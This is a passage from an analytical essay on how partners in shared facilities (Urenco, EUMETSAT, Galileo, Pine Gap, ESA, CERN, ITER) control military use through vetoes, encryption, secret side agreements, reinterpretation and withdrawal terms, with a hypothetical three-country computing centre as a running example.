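Britain has tested the Almelo treaty more directly. In November 2024 the government announced that it was exploring a new fuel cycle for defence reactors that would respect the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Britain's 1995 moratorium on producing fissile material (UK Parliament, *Defence Nuclear Enterprise*, 2024). By July 2026 it had formally asked Urenco for help, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). Urenco told the Berlin newspaper taz that the work would take place at Capenhurst and that the government, not Urenco, had initiated it.

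The Dutch foreign minister informed parliament by letter on 29 June (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2026). *Den Haag hängt mit drin*, an article in the left-wing German daily junge Welt, reports that he wrote that his government had to agree because the treaty covered the British plan. It adds that Britain had secured a clause in 1970 allowing military enrichment in special cases. The treaty's articles contain no such clause, and Britain's case rests on what Article VI leaves out.

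The German opposition politician Mareike Hermeier argues that the unanimity rule amounts to a veto. Taz's *Schleichende Militarisierung von Urenco* reports that the German government replied only that Britain does not plan to use uranium enriched in Germany. This leaves open whether engineers at Gronau, where Urenco has its research division, may assist.

Hermeier is probably right about only some parts of the project. Delivering fuel from Capenhurst to the Royal Navy is not an export from the three countries, so Germany has no obvious vote on it. But the Joint Committee must agree unanimously on the site of any major new installation Urenco needs and on questions about safeguards, so Germany could block either decision. Arbitration might not help a partner that objected, because any of the three governments can stop the arbitration on security grounds.

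British submarine reactors run on uranium enriched to more than 93 per cent, according to *Nuclear Naivety* in the newsletter Brawl Street Journal. Article VI allows Urenco to produce this uranium if it is not for weapons, even though it is weapons-grade. If Urenco did produce it, the partners would have to trust Britain about what happened to it after delivery, or negotiate further inspections.

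There is no sign that Germany has tried to use a veto. Bauchmüller, Hulverscheidt and Ismar report in *Bund plant Milliardeneinstieg bei Atomkonzern Urenco* that the German government is considering buying a stake in Urenco worth about €4 billion and wants to take part in modernising Britain's nuclear deterrent. The British and Dutch states already own a third of the company each, while the energy companies RWE and E.ON own the German third. A stake would give Berlin influence over ordinary business decisions, in addition to its vote in the Joint Committee.

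### Weather data in a crisis

Weather data lose their military value quickly. Last week's cloud cover data are of little use to an air force planning a raid. A supplier can therefore deny the air force most of what it needs by withholding new data, even though the supplier cannot recall data it has already sent.

In 1998 EUMETSAT and NOAA, the American weather agency, agreed to share the work of observing the weather from polar orbit. EUMETSAT operates the European Metop satellites, and NOAA supplied some of their instruments, including a camera that records clouds and sea temperature and a microwave sensor that measures air temperature through cloud. In return, the United States obtained a right to have data from these instruments withheld from an adversary in a crisis or war.

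This right in effect gives the United States a veto over the distribution of data from American instruments. It resembles the space station rule, under which each partner judges the use of the parts it supplied. But EUMETSAT controls Metop, so the United States depends on European operators to carry out its request.

The operators need two methods of restricting access because the data reach users by two routes. Metop broadcasts some data directly to any ground station below it. EUMETSAT cannot choose who is within range, so it has to encrypt the American instruments' data and give the keys only to approved stations. The satellite also sends its recordings to EUMETSAT's own ground station for processing and distribution, and EUMETSAT can close an individual user's access to these data.

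The veto does not cover the European instruments on the same satellites, which include an infrared sensor that measures temperature and humidity and a radar that measures wind over the sea. An adversary would still receive data from these instruments and could also consult public forecasts that other countries had computed with the withheld measurements. Withholding the measurements would make the adversary's own forecasts worse, but it would probably still have usable weather information.

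No wartime use of this right is publicly known. Its main effect so far may have been to make the American government comfortable putting its instruments on a satellite it does not control.

### Galileo's encrypted signal

The United States objected to the radio frequencies that the Europeans planned to use for Galileo. American forces wanted to be able to jam civil navigation signals over a battlefield, so that an enemy could not navigate by them, while still using the M-code, a new encrypted GPS signal. The EU considered placing Galileo's own encrypted signal in the same part of the spectrum as the M-code, so jamming it would also have jammed the M-code.

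Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defense secretary, wrote to European defence ministers in December 2001 to warn of Galileo's consequences for NATO. The United States had no vote in the Galileo programme, but most EU members were its military allies. In June 2004 the two sides signed an agreement under which the EU used a different signal design. The Galileo signal and the American M-code are both centred on 1,575.42 MHz, but the M-code is strongest about 10 MHz either side of that frequency and the Galileo signal about 15 MHz either side. This makes it easier for American forces to jam the Galileo signal without losing the M-code.

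The agreement therefore protects the American ability to deny Galileo locally by force, but it does not let the United States order the EU to switch off a signal or refuse it to a particular user. The published text requires the signals to be compatible but leaves the detailed tests of military compatibility to separate documents, some of which the two sides classified. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much interference the governments agreed to tolerate.

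Galileo's encrypted signal carries its Public Regulated Service, which is for governments and users they authorise, such as police forces, border guards and armies. A 2011 EU decision lets each member state choose whether to use the service, who may use it on its territory and for what purposes, including security. Galileo's official status as a civil system under civil control refers to who runs it. A member state can still give receivers to its army, and a neutral member such as Austria cannot veto that use.

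A country outside the EU needs an agreement with the Union before it can use the service. Britain, which had helped build Galileo, lost its place in the service when it left the EU. In a security emergency, the member states can also give instructions on how to operate the whole system, normally by a unanimous decision in the Council. Each state can therefore block such an instruction, though the EU's foreign policy chief may act first if there is no time for a vote. No wartime shutdown of Galileo is publicly known.

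### Comparing the three methods

Refusing to deliver is an effective control only until the goods have been handed over. A government that has received Urenco's uranium can keep it for decades, and its former partners can only inspect, protest or refuse the next order. Inspectors can at least measure the uranium, but they could not be sure of finding every copy of an AI model's weights.

Cutting off data requires less trust because the user continually needs new data. EUMETSAT can withhold today's images without finding out how a military used yesterday's. But withholding new data would do little to control data that remain useful, such as a detailed map of the seabed. It also fails if a friendly country passes the data on to the user.

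Encryption gives the closest control over individual users if the operator can change the keys. If an enemy captures a Galileo receiver, the operator can let its keys expire so that it loses the encrypted signal. But encryption does not show what an authorised user does with the signal. A police force with valid keys could lend its receivers to an army, and they would still work. The EU mostly avoids this problem by letting each member state decide which uses to allow.

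The methods also differ in who can make a mistake and how quickly others can correct it. A power station usually has fuel stocks and time to find another supplier if the Joint Committee wrongly blocks a shipment, but a rescue helicopter may lose its most secure signal mid-flight if an operator wrongly withdraws a navigation key. Partners who can cut off a service instantly therefore need a faster way to restore it than a unanimous committee vote.

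## Secret and unpublished side arrangements

Outsiders can learn much more about some side arrangements than about others. When the United States and the EU settled their dispute over Galileo's signals, they published the main agreement but classified some of the technical documents. The space station partners dealt with military use partly in letters outside their treaty.

Anyone can read a *separate public letter*, but a parliament that votes only on the main text may never debate it. Outsiders may not know about an *unpublished understanding*, such as a private letter or a spoken promise between two leaders. Outsiders often know that a *classified annex* exists because the main agreement mentions it, but they can't read it.

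Governments sometimes use unpublished side arrangements to keep a contested point out of a ratification debate. If the treaty for the computing centre openly gave Brava a veto over military jobs, Arden's opposition could campaign against the whole treaty over it. Side arrangements also protect technical secrets, since a published limit on radio interference might help an enemy plan its jamming. And a private letter lets each government describe the bargain differently at home. Arden's minister can tell parliament that no foreigner controls the army's research, while Brava's minister promises his that Arden will always ask first.

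### When a letter binds a government

Under Article 2 of the Vienna Convention, a letter or minute can be a treaty if the governments meant to commit themselves. The United Nations treaty series lists a 1954 exchange of notes between the United States and Belgium, with an agreed minute, as "constituting an agreement". In a 1948 exchange, the United States and Pakistan agreed to treat an American air transport agreement with India as if Pakistan had concluded it too.

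Lawyers infer this intention mainly from the wording and the circumstances, so a minister who signs the minutes of a meeting can commit his country without intending to. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were binding, although Bahrain's minister said he had only meant to record a political understanding. The convention does not cover spoken promises, but Article 3 leaves open whether they are binding on other grounds.

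Under Article 31, a letter between some of the parties counts as context for the main treaty only if the others accepted it as related. Suppose Arden secretly writes to Brava that "peaceful purposes" excludes all military jobs. Corin has never seen the letter, so Brava can't use it as context to interpret the three-country agreement. Brava can still hold Arden to the letter as a separate promise.

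Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register every international agreement with the UN, which then publishes it. No party may invoke an unregistered agreement before a UN organ, including the International Court of Justice, but the agreement is still valid, as the court confirmed in the Qatar case. The penalty is mild for a secret letter, because two governments that want to hide it are unlikely to argue about it in open court. Article 102 also doesn't stop them from taking the letter to a private arbitration tribunal.

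### The Quebec Agreement

On 19 August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill approved a secret agreement in Quebec that gave Britain and the United States a veto over each other's use of the atomic bomb. The agreement covered "Tube Alloys", the British code name for work on the bomb. In the text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the two leaders promised that they would never use the bomb against each other and would "not use it against third parties without each other's consent". Neither country could give information about the project to anyone else unless the other agreed.

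Each government had the same veto on paper, but the United States was paying for most of the production, so it would probably have a bomb first. For some years, only Britain's veto would have any practical effect.

Britain could block an American atomic attack. In return, Churchill disclaimed any interest in the industrial and commercial benefits of atomic energy after the war, beyond what the American president considered fair.

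The leaders also set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian. It was to agree on the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle questions about what the agreement meant. The committee had no voting rule, and both governments kept control over it. Canada had no veto over the weapon.

### British consent in July 1945

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed a note on the atomic bomb at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, in September 1944. In the note, published as Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), they wrote that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", which left the formal decision for later. They also agreed to keep the matter secret and to continue their full collaboration after Japan's defeat.

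At a Pentagon meeting of the Combined Policy Committee on the morning of 4 July 1945, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson gave Britain's consent to using the atomic bomb against Japan, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). He added that Churchill might want to discuss the matter with President Harry Truman at their coming meeting in Berlin. The committee noted that both governments had agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan.

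Britain approved the use of the bomb against a named enemy and left the other decisions to the United States. The published minutes specify no target, date, number of bombs or condition. Britain consented twelve days before the Americans first tested a bomb and about a month before they dropped one on Hiroshima.

The State Department's historians write in a note to the minutes that the Quebec Agreement required Britain's consent to the attack. The Americans obtained and recorded that consent, so they respected the veto at least in form. This is weak evidence that Britain could have stopped the attack, because by refusing it would have caused a crisis with its main wartime ally, and the British government could not have explained the refusal in public without revealing the bomb.

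### How Britain lost the veto

In November 1945 Truman, Britain's new prime minister, Clement Attlee, and Canada's Mackenzie King signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Officials began to draft a replacement for the Quebec Agreement, but the effort ran into trouble. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department's atomic affairs adviser, Arneson, the American members of the committee asked whether Article 102 of the UN Charter would oblige them to register the new agreement. They also worried that publishing it would disrupt UN talks on international control of atomic energy.

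In April 1946 the British suggested recording the new terms in the committee's minutes instead. The Americans, with Canadian support, replied that a minute would also have to be registered because it would still change the basis of the cooperation. The Quebec Agreement did not have to be registered because it predated the UN Charter. The three governments could therefore keep their old secret agreement but could not easily replace it with a new one.

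Article 102 may also have been a convenient objection. Britain had announced that it would build reactors to produce plutonium, and American officials doubted they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack. When Attlee complained, Truman answered that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant more.

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted the exchange of atomic information with other countries. It did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Legislators therefore did not know that the act restricted cooperation Roosevelt had promised.

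Two powerful senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, objected when they learned of the secret consent requirement. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records a meeting with them in November 1947. The senators believed that the United States needed consent from both Britain and Canada to use the atomic bomb, but only British consent was required. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, explained that the British had feared reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in a European war.

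Lovett planned to end the veto and to obtain most of Britain's stockpile of more than 3,000 tons of uranium, which the American weapons programme wanted. Vandenberg approved, but said he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if Lovett failed. The threat was serious because Britain badly needed money from the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe.

Lovett did not want to trade aid for uranium openly. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members of the Combined Policy* (1947) record his view that no British government could be expected to sell such an asset for the sum on offer. But he warned his colleagues that unless they settled the matter soon, Congress might debate it alongside the Marshall Plan. In December he told the British and Canadians that Washington had brought the talks forward to keep the subject out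 of that debate, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947). He suggested recording the result informally, perhaps in an agreed minute.

The committee adopted the minute on 7 January 1948 and called it a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement pending a permanent agreement. It replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended the British veto. The United States received all the uranium produced in the Belgian Congo for two years and a large part of the British stockpile. Britain received American information in nine agreed areas and was no longer bound by Churchill's commercial concession. Lovett told Congress's atomic energy committee that the information exchange seemed "heavily loaded in our favor" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948).

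Lovett also assured the committee that the minute "is not a treaty" and did not need the Senate's approval. He was using the word as American constitutional law does, for agreements that two thirds of the Senate must approve. An agreement outside that definition can still bind the country internationally. Under the argument the Americans had used in 1946, this minute also needed registering, because it replaced the Quebec Agreement. Arneson does not explain why the objection no longer mattered. By then the UN talks were deadlocked, so publicity would have done them less harm.

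### Truman's unwritten promise

Attlee regained a little of the veto for about a day in December 1950. In November, during the Korean War, Truman had given reporters the impression that he was considering using the bomb against China, and Attlee flew to Washington. On 7 December Truman told him that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*, reports that Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it any better.

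The next day Lovett reminded Truman how angry Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had been about the Quebec Agreement. For the public communiqué, the president and his advisers drafted two sentences stating only that Truman hoped never to use the bomb and wished to keep Attlee informed. The British accepted them.

American officials then wanted the British to delete the promise to consult from the minutes, because Truman had corrected it. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files. Each government now had a record to support its own account of the bargain. The British account would have been of little use in a crisis, since Britain had publicly agreed to the weaker version.

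### "Full knowledge and concurrence" at Pine Gap

Australians and Americans jointly run a ground station for American intelligence satellites at Pine Gap, near Alice Springs in central Australia. Australian ministers say that the station operates with their "full knowledge and concurrence". Unlike Britain's veto, which was secret, this rule has been published, but the governments have classified most of the facts that someone would need to apply it.

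The Strategist's *The US–Australian joint facilities and the invention of General Knowledge* (2013) summarises how Australia's defence minister, Stephen Smith, defined "full knowledge and concurrence" that year. *Full knowledge* means that Australia has "a full and detailed understanding" of any capability or activity on its territory or using its assets. *Concurrence* means that Australia approves the presence of a capability or function in support of agreed goals. Smith added that this "does not mean that Australia approves every activity or tasking undertaken". A tasking is an instruction to collect particular information.

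Under these definitions, Australia has a veto over the station's capabilities, but not over each use of them. If the United States wants to add equipment that intercepts a new type of signal, Australia can refuse. Once Australia has agreed, the United States can choose targets without asking again.

According to Rod Lyon's Strategist article, parts of the Australian Labor Party had wanted much more. They demanded joint control over the orders the US Navy sent through another station, at North West Cape, so that Australia could block an order to fire nuclear weapons. Gough Whitlam, a future prime minister, called this "no annihilation without representation". In Lyon's account, Bob Hawke, prime minister from 1983 to 1991, persuaded the party to accept concurrence instead of control. Lyon adds that earlier governments had followed much the same policy.

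In *Parliamentary Statement by the Prime Minister on the Joint Defence Facilities*, Hawke (1988) said that the Australian government could be sure it knew about every aspect of Pine Gap's operations, with Australians working throughout. He said that only a handful of Australian officials had worked on the station's central operations in the 1970s and early 1980s, but that their share would rise to about 30 per cent within two or three years and an Australian would become deputy chief of the station.

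Hawke also gave parliament a public side letter, an exchange of notes with the United States that extended the arrangement for ten years and raised the notice required to end it from one year to three. Australia gained secure access to the intelligence but weakened its threat to close the station. Hawke said the two governments had previously agreed that, in public, they would describe the functions of Pine Gap and Nurrungar, a missile-warning station in South Australia, only as a pair.

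### What the critics say

Declassified Australia's *The Myth of a 'Joint' Pine Gap* (2026), a piece of campaigning journalism, argues that the United States controls the station and Australia helps to run it. The chief is always an American, most requests for intelligence come from Washington and American military commands, and Australia has no independent control of the satellites or the collection software. The article also says that during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war the United States put Pine Gap on nuclear alert without telling Whitlam, then prime minister. That would be a failure of knowledge as well as consent, though the alert came before Hawke's reforms.

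The critics also dispute the staffing figures. The defence minister Richard Marles has said that half the people at Pine Gap are Australian. Declassified Australia uses estimates by Nautilus Institute researchers to argue that only about 50 of some 800 staff are Australian officials in operations or analysis. Many of the other Australians are guards, cooks, cleaners and gardeners. But the article also says that about 180 people of both nationalities do intelligence work. The 50 Australians would be 28 per cent of that group, close to the share that Hawke promised.

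The figure of "half" is therefore misleading, but the estimates support the claim that Australians work inside the operations. Whether this gives their government full knowledge depends on what the Americans show them, and the public can't check that. Marles accepts that "knowledge" does not extend to every precise detail.

The article's argument about a leaked US National Security Agency document is weaker. The document prohibits the Americans from operating the station "for any purpose" without Australia's "Full Knowledge and Compliance". The article takes "Compliance" to mean that Australia obeys orders, but the sentence restricts the Americans. One odd word in an internal document is poor evidence of what the governments agreed, and it may be a mistake.

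The more serious gap is that Smith's definitions provide no way for Australia to object to a particular operation, and giving three years' notice would not stop one. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and the foreign minister, Penny Wong, refused to say whether the United States had used Pine Gap when it bombed Iran. Albanese called the attack "unilateral". Under Smith's definition, the United States could have acted alone and still used the station, because Australia had approved the relevant function years before.

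Ministers may also approve new functions with little public debate. The Canberra Times quotes Marles telling parliament that the framework is "not set and forget" and changes with technology and threats. As defence minister, Pyne (2019) acknowledged in *Ministerial Statement* that relatively few people are briefed on the most sensitive work, and argued that governments should therefore make occasional public statements. Even then, voters depend on the ministers who approved a function to disclose it.

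### Whether a secret veto is worth having

A veto is effective partly because its holder can complain in public if it is ignored. If Arden ignores a published veto, Brava's minister can call a press conference, and Arden's voters will see that their government broke a promise. To complain about a secret veto, the minister must first admit that he hid it from his own parliament. Attlee's government gave up the Quebec veto without a public debate, because British voters didn't know it existed.

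Secret promises are also easy to break by accident. Congress restricted atomic cooperation before it knew what Roosevelt had agreed to. Lovett told the British in 1947 that most of the American negotiators were new to the subject and had struggled to work out the basis of the three countries' relations.

Publicity would probably not have saved the British veto. The most powerful objections came from US senators once they learned of it. Britain also needed American money and information, so it might have traded away even a public veto. The case does not show how much of Britain's weakness came from secrecy and how much from dependence on the United States.

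Defenders of secret arrangements reply that without secrecy the concession would not be made at all. The senators' anger supports this argument, since it suggests that the Senate would have rejected the Quebec veto. Britain also held the veto when the United States decided to use atomic bombs in 1945, the only such decision any country has made. However, the whole bomb project was secret, so Roosevelt never had to choose between a public veto and a private one. An American president would find it harder to keep such an agreement from Congress today, because a 1972 law requires the executive to send Congress the text of its international agreements. Secret ones go to the foreign affairs committees in confidence.

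Partners can also publish the veto and classify only the details of the work. Lyon proposes that any country wanting a new joint facility in Australia should accept a public description detailed enough for an informed debate. Arden and Brava could likewise announce that military jobs need Brava's consent but keep each job's description secret. Brava could then say publicly that it had refused a job, without revealing what the software does. Arden's government would have to defend the veto in parliament and might lose the vote, but Brava would then at least learn, before paying for the machines, that the promise was unlikely to last.

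## Reinterpretation, exclusion and withdrawal

A published limit can lose its force without any change in its wording. Article II of the European Space Agency (ESA) convention, which the European governments cited in their 1988 letter about the space station, still refers to "exclusively peaceful purposes". Yet in November 2025 ESA's members gave the agency a mandate for defence work under the same convention.

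### How ESA reads "exclusively peaceful"

ESA kept out of open defence work for its first decades. EUISS's *Space and security policy in Europe*, a paper written in about 2003 by the EU's security research institute, reports that the clause in its convention had traditionally held the agency back. However, ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands had already tested Helios-1, a military reconnaissance satellite. Shortly before the paper appeared, ESA re-examined the convention and concluded that it did not restrict defence programmes. The agency also introduced security clearances.

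ESA's member states were slower than the lawyers to accept this. Jan Wörner, who headed ESA from 2015 to 2021, told a conference in Helsinki that he would normally agree that defence is peaceful. But he said the member states had a "rather radical interpretation" of the phrase, so ESA was not working on any military project (Jersey Evening Post).

In June 2025 ESA's council cleared the way for European Resilience from Space, a programme that ESA (2025) described as using satellites for "resilience and security purposes", at first mainly through frequent, detailed images of the Earth. Ministers adopted a resolution on *Elevating the Future of Europe through Space* in Bremen that November. According to the extract in ESA's *Press Conference* slides, the agency's status as an intergovernmental organisation gives it "the credentials and tools" to develop space systems "for security and defence".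 The extract omits some words just before "for security and defence". In its announcement, ESA (2025) used a narrower phrase, "non-aggressive defence purposes", and called the mandate "an historic change".

A few months later ESA played down the change, telling the journalist Andrew Parsonson, in *What does “exclusively peaceful” really mean?*, that it and its members had "consistently" understood the clause to prohibit only aggressive activities. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer he interviewed, agrees that this has been their understanding for at least the last twenty years and points out that the members voted for programmes with defence aspects during that time.

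Wörner, who was in a good position to know, said that the members interpreted the clause more strictly than he did. That is hard to reconcile with "consistently". It also counts against the possibility that the members had believed all along that defence work was lawful and chose not to do it, in which case only their policy changed in 2025. Most likely, ESA's lawyers settled on the non-aggressive reading by about 2003, and some governments resisted it until the war in Ukraine.

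Persoz (2023) raises the familiar objection, for space law in general, that this reading makes the word "peaceful" redundant. That is a good argument about what the drafters of 1975 meant, but it matters less for what ESA may do now. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, lawyers also consider the parties' later agreements about a treaty's meaning, and practice that shows such agreement. A resolution by all the members is much better evidence of such agreement than the unnoticed military telephone calls on Intelsat.

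Reinterpreting ESA's convention instead of amending it also deprived individual member states of a veto. Every member state must accept an amendment, so Austria or Ireland, which are both neutral, could have vetoed the deletion of "exclusively peaceful". But European Resilience from Space is an optional programme, which members can approve by a majority. A neutral state that disapproves can decline to pay for the programme but cannot stop the others, and its compulsory contributions still help to maintain the agency that runs it.

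The members put about €1.3 billion into the programme, and defence ministries provide a growing share of ESA's money, according to Key4biz's *Spazio, Aschbacher (Esa): “Autonomia è urgenza per l’Europa”*. Germany's defence ministry is contributing about €292 million to the agency (DLR's *ESA Council meeting at Ministerial level 2025 in Bremen* (2025)). Parsonson worries that this will leave less money for other work. Governments pledged €167 million for one part of the new programme, against a request for €100 million, and a little over €2.9 billion for human and robotic exploration, against a request for €3.7 billion. Exploration still got slightly more cash than in the previous three years, so these figures show what governments now prefer but do not prove that money moved from exploration to defence.

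In April 2026 ESA and the European Defence Agency, an EU body, agreed to share the cost of a study of Europe's military and security needs in Earth observation up to 2040 and beyond (The Brussels Times' *ESA, EDA join forces to boost Europe’s Earth observation capabilities* (2026)). The new reading of Article II also affects the space station. In 1988 the Europeans' reference to the article could be read as a promise to keep military work out of their laboratory. If the clause prohibits only aggression, the same promise allows them to test a missile-warning sensor there.

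### Civil clauses and the DESY laboratory

German universities and laboratories have their own version of the purpose clause, the *civil clause*, which is a pledge to do research only for civilian and peaceful ends. The occupying powers imposed the first in 1946 on the Technical University of Berlin, which had worked on the V2 rocket. More than 70 German institutions now have one, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays by scientists who want to keep the clauses. Many are voluntary declarations, which the institution can drop without outside approval.

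DESY, a particle-physics and X-ray laboratory in Hamburg, has such a pledge in its guiding principles. In June 2024 its directors opened a discussion on whether the restriction was still appropriate, and opponents soon started a petition.

Supporters of opening civilian laboratories to military research have three main reasons. An expert commission that advises the German government on research recommended relaxing the strict separation of civil and military work so that each could benefit from the other's results. A joint committee of Germany's national academy and its main research funder said that some civil clauses may infringe the constitutional freedom of scientists who want to do defence research. Third, if governments raise defence spending at the expense of civilian science, a laboratory that refuses military projects may have to shrink. Since 2022 many Germans would add that a publicly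 funded laboratory should help to defend the public.

Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, replies that military projects need secrecy, which conflicts with open publication and would keep some foreign researchers out. Many of his colleagues chose the laboratory because it did no military work. He also fears that DESY, which is in the middle of a large city, could become a target for hackers or, in a war, for missiles. John Ellis, a theorist at King's College London who has long worked with CERN, adds that military work might damage DESY's partnership with CERN. He recalls a visit to a possible partner institute that ended early once the hosts mentioned their military lasers.

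Ellis's own evidence suggests that DESY could limit this damage. CERN works with some institutes that have military groups, provided a fence separates those groups from their civilian colleagues. Ellis doubts that DESY would want a fence across its campus. His worry about the character of the place is fair, but a fence would do less harm than the end of the partnership.

Glazov argues, less convincingly, that military research at DESY would deter future investors like Russia. Russia paid roughly 27 per cent of the construction costs of the European XFEL, a large X-ray laser near Hamburg whose accelerator DESY operates. But it lost most of the benefit of that investment after 2022, while DESY was still entirely civilian. The argument is stronger for the laser's other partners, who have no vote on DESY's guiding principles and could find themselves sharing a site and a staff with a military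 laboratory that they never agreed to join.

Governments can permit or encourage military research without waiting for institutions to change their own policies. Bavaria passed a law in 2024 that rules out civil clauses at its universities. Japan's main scientific council has renounced military research since 1950, but in 2015 the defence ministry began offering grants directly to universities. The council reaffirmed its pledge two years later, but each university now has to turn down money to keep it. The Belgian region of Flanders had long refused to fund military research at civil institutions. It began to allow this in 2018 as long as the work did not support offensive weapons, a condition close to ESA's formula.

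### The EU's research and digital funds

The European Union acted more openly and changed its law. Horizon Europe, its main research programme, requires an "exclusive focus on civil applications". The European Parliament's *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget* (2025), adopted on 16 December, creates a "targeted exception" to that rule. The member governments had promised in November to approve Parliament's version.

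The exception covers one scheme for growing companies, which now lets the EU's innovation fund buy shares in firms that develop critical defence technologies. A related scheme for start-ups may support products with possible military uses while promoting their civilian use. Ordinary Horizon Europe grants to universities remain civil. The change to the Digital Europe programme, which helps pay for the EU's shared supercomputers, is wider. The programme should now support potentially dual-use projects under all its objectives.

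The new purpose also brought new limits on who may take part. Only companies established in the EU, Ukraine or certain other countries of the European Economic Area, such as Norway, can receive the defence investments, and companies under outside control must provide guarantees. Britain and Switzerland pay into Horizon Europe, but companies established there are not eligible. Britain was already outside the fund that buys the shares. A partner that joined a civil programme may therefore be treated as a security risk once the others add defence.

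Parliament stated that the exception applies within the current EU budget, which ends in 2027, and does not prejudge the next one. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor to Horizon Europe for 2028 to 2034. Parliament and the governments will decide in the budget negotiations whether that programme keeps a civil-only rule. Because the exception has an end date, they at least have to debate it again, whereas ESA's new reading will continue until its members adopt another.

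### How four projects treated Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its partners in joint installations had to decide whether to keep working with it, and their decisions differed widely.

| Project | Russia's position | What the partners did | What they still needed from Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Observer, with cooperation agreements | Let the agreements expire in 2024 | Some money, equipment and specialists |
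| European XFEL | Shareholder that paid about 27% of construction | Suspended cooperation, but the Russian shareholder kept its shares | Mainly its share of running costs |
| ITER | Full member | Continued | Major parts that Russia had not yet delivered |
| Space station | Full partner | Continued | Engines and fuel to hold the station's orbit |

CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022. Altmann and colleagues report that at the end of 2023 its Council decided not to renew the agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes. They describe this as a break with the practice CERN had kept to even during the Cold War, and identify only one precedent, the exclusion of Serbia and Montenegro under a UN Security Council decision. CERN kept its agreement, under restrictions, with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, which is an international organisation in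 its own right.

Russia built one of the ring-shaped magnets that hold ITER's hot fuel in place, and shipped it from St Petersburg in November 2022, nine months into the war. On the space station, Russian craft provided much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, while American solar panels supplied part of the Russian section's electricity. NASA and its Russian counterpart agreed in July 2022 to carry each other's astronauts. That month Russia also announced that it would leave the station after 2024, but in 2023 it agreed to stay until 2028.

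The size of Russia's past payments does not explain these differences. Russia had paid a far larger share of the X-ray laser than of ITER, where its share was about 9 per cent, yet it kept its full rights only at ITER. The laser was already running, so the other partners could use what Russia had paid for. ITER's partners were still waiting for Russian parts, and the station's partners relied on Russian engines every month.

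Partners did not always keep working with Russia when they needed its contribution, however. In March 2022 ESA suspended its joint Mars mission with Russia, although the European rover depended on a Russian rocket and landing platform and was due to launch that September. ESA now plans to launch it in 2028. The members of FAIR, the German accelerator project, also accepted higher costs to continue without Russia. Both projects could be delayed, but the space station could not go without propulsion while its partners designed a replacement.

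Legal terms also made Russia easier to exclude from CERN than from ITER or the space station. CERN's agreements with Russia had expiry dates, so its Council only had to let them lapse. The ITER and space station agreements contain no article on expelling a member. To remove Russia from ITER, Europe and the United States would have needed China and India to agree. There are too few cases to tell how much each factor counted, but partners found it easiest to exclude Russia where they could wait or replace what it supplied.

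A suspended partner may still hold a veto over changes to a facility's governing rules. The European XFEL, an X-ray laser, belongs to a German limited company, and German law requires three quarters of the votes cast to amend such a company's articles. If Russia's votes match its 27 per cent contribution, it could still block an amendment while its scientists are shut out of the experiments.

### Notice, debts and tribunals

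A partner that dislikes the new terms can leave, but most agreements make it wait and pay.

| Agreement | Earliest exit after notice | What the leaving state still owes | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | End of the following financial year | Contributions until it leaves | International Court of Justice, unless the states agree on another method |
| ESA | End of the following financial year | Its share of spending commitments made while it was a member | Arbitrators, at either side's request |
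| ITER | End of the following financial year, with no notice possible in the first ten years | Its full construction contribution, plus decommissioning costs if it leaves during operation | Arbitrators, only if both sides agree |
| Space station | One year | Some continuing duties, such as those on liability | Arbitrators, only if the partners concerned agree |

Under the rule that CERN, ESA and ITER share, a state that gives notice at any time in 2027 leaves at the end of 2028. ITER has the strictest financial terms of the four. Euratom, as host, may not withdraw at all, and any other member that leaves must still finish paying for the reactor. The space station agreement has the shortest notice period but leaves the terms of departure to negotiation, with special rules for Canada's equipment.

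Members of CERN and ESA can take disputes to binding tribunals. If the CERN Council approved a project that Austria regarded as military, Austria could bring a case against a member that supported it at the International Court of Justice. A neutral member of ESA could ask arbitrators whether the new defence programme is compatible with "exclusively peaceful purposes", and neither the agency nor the other members could refuse arbitration. No such case is publicly known. An ESA member that objected would probably struggle to win after the Bremen resolution, particularly if its own minister had supported the resolution.

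CERN and ESA, the two projects with compulsory procedures, have members that are nearly all European and mostly allied. Governments seem most willing to accept a court when they think they are unlikely to need it, though the United States, Russia and China are also wary of international courts in general.

### Exit as a substitute for a veto

Suppose the computing centre cost $1 billion to build and costs $100 million a year to run. Corin's share of both is 15 per cent. Its partners then decide by majority that "peaceful purposes" covers Arden's tank-spotting software, and Corin threatens to leave.

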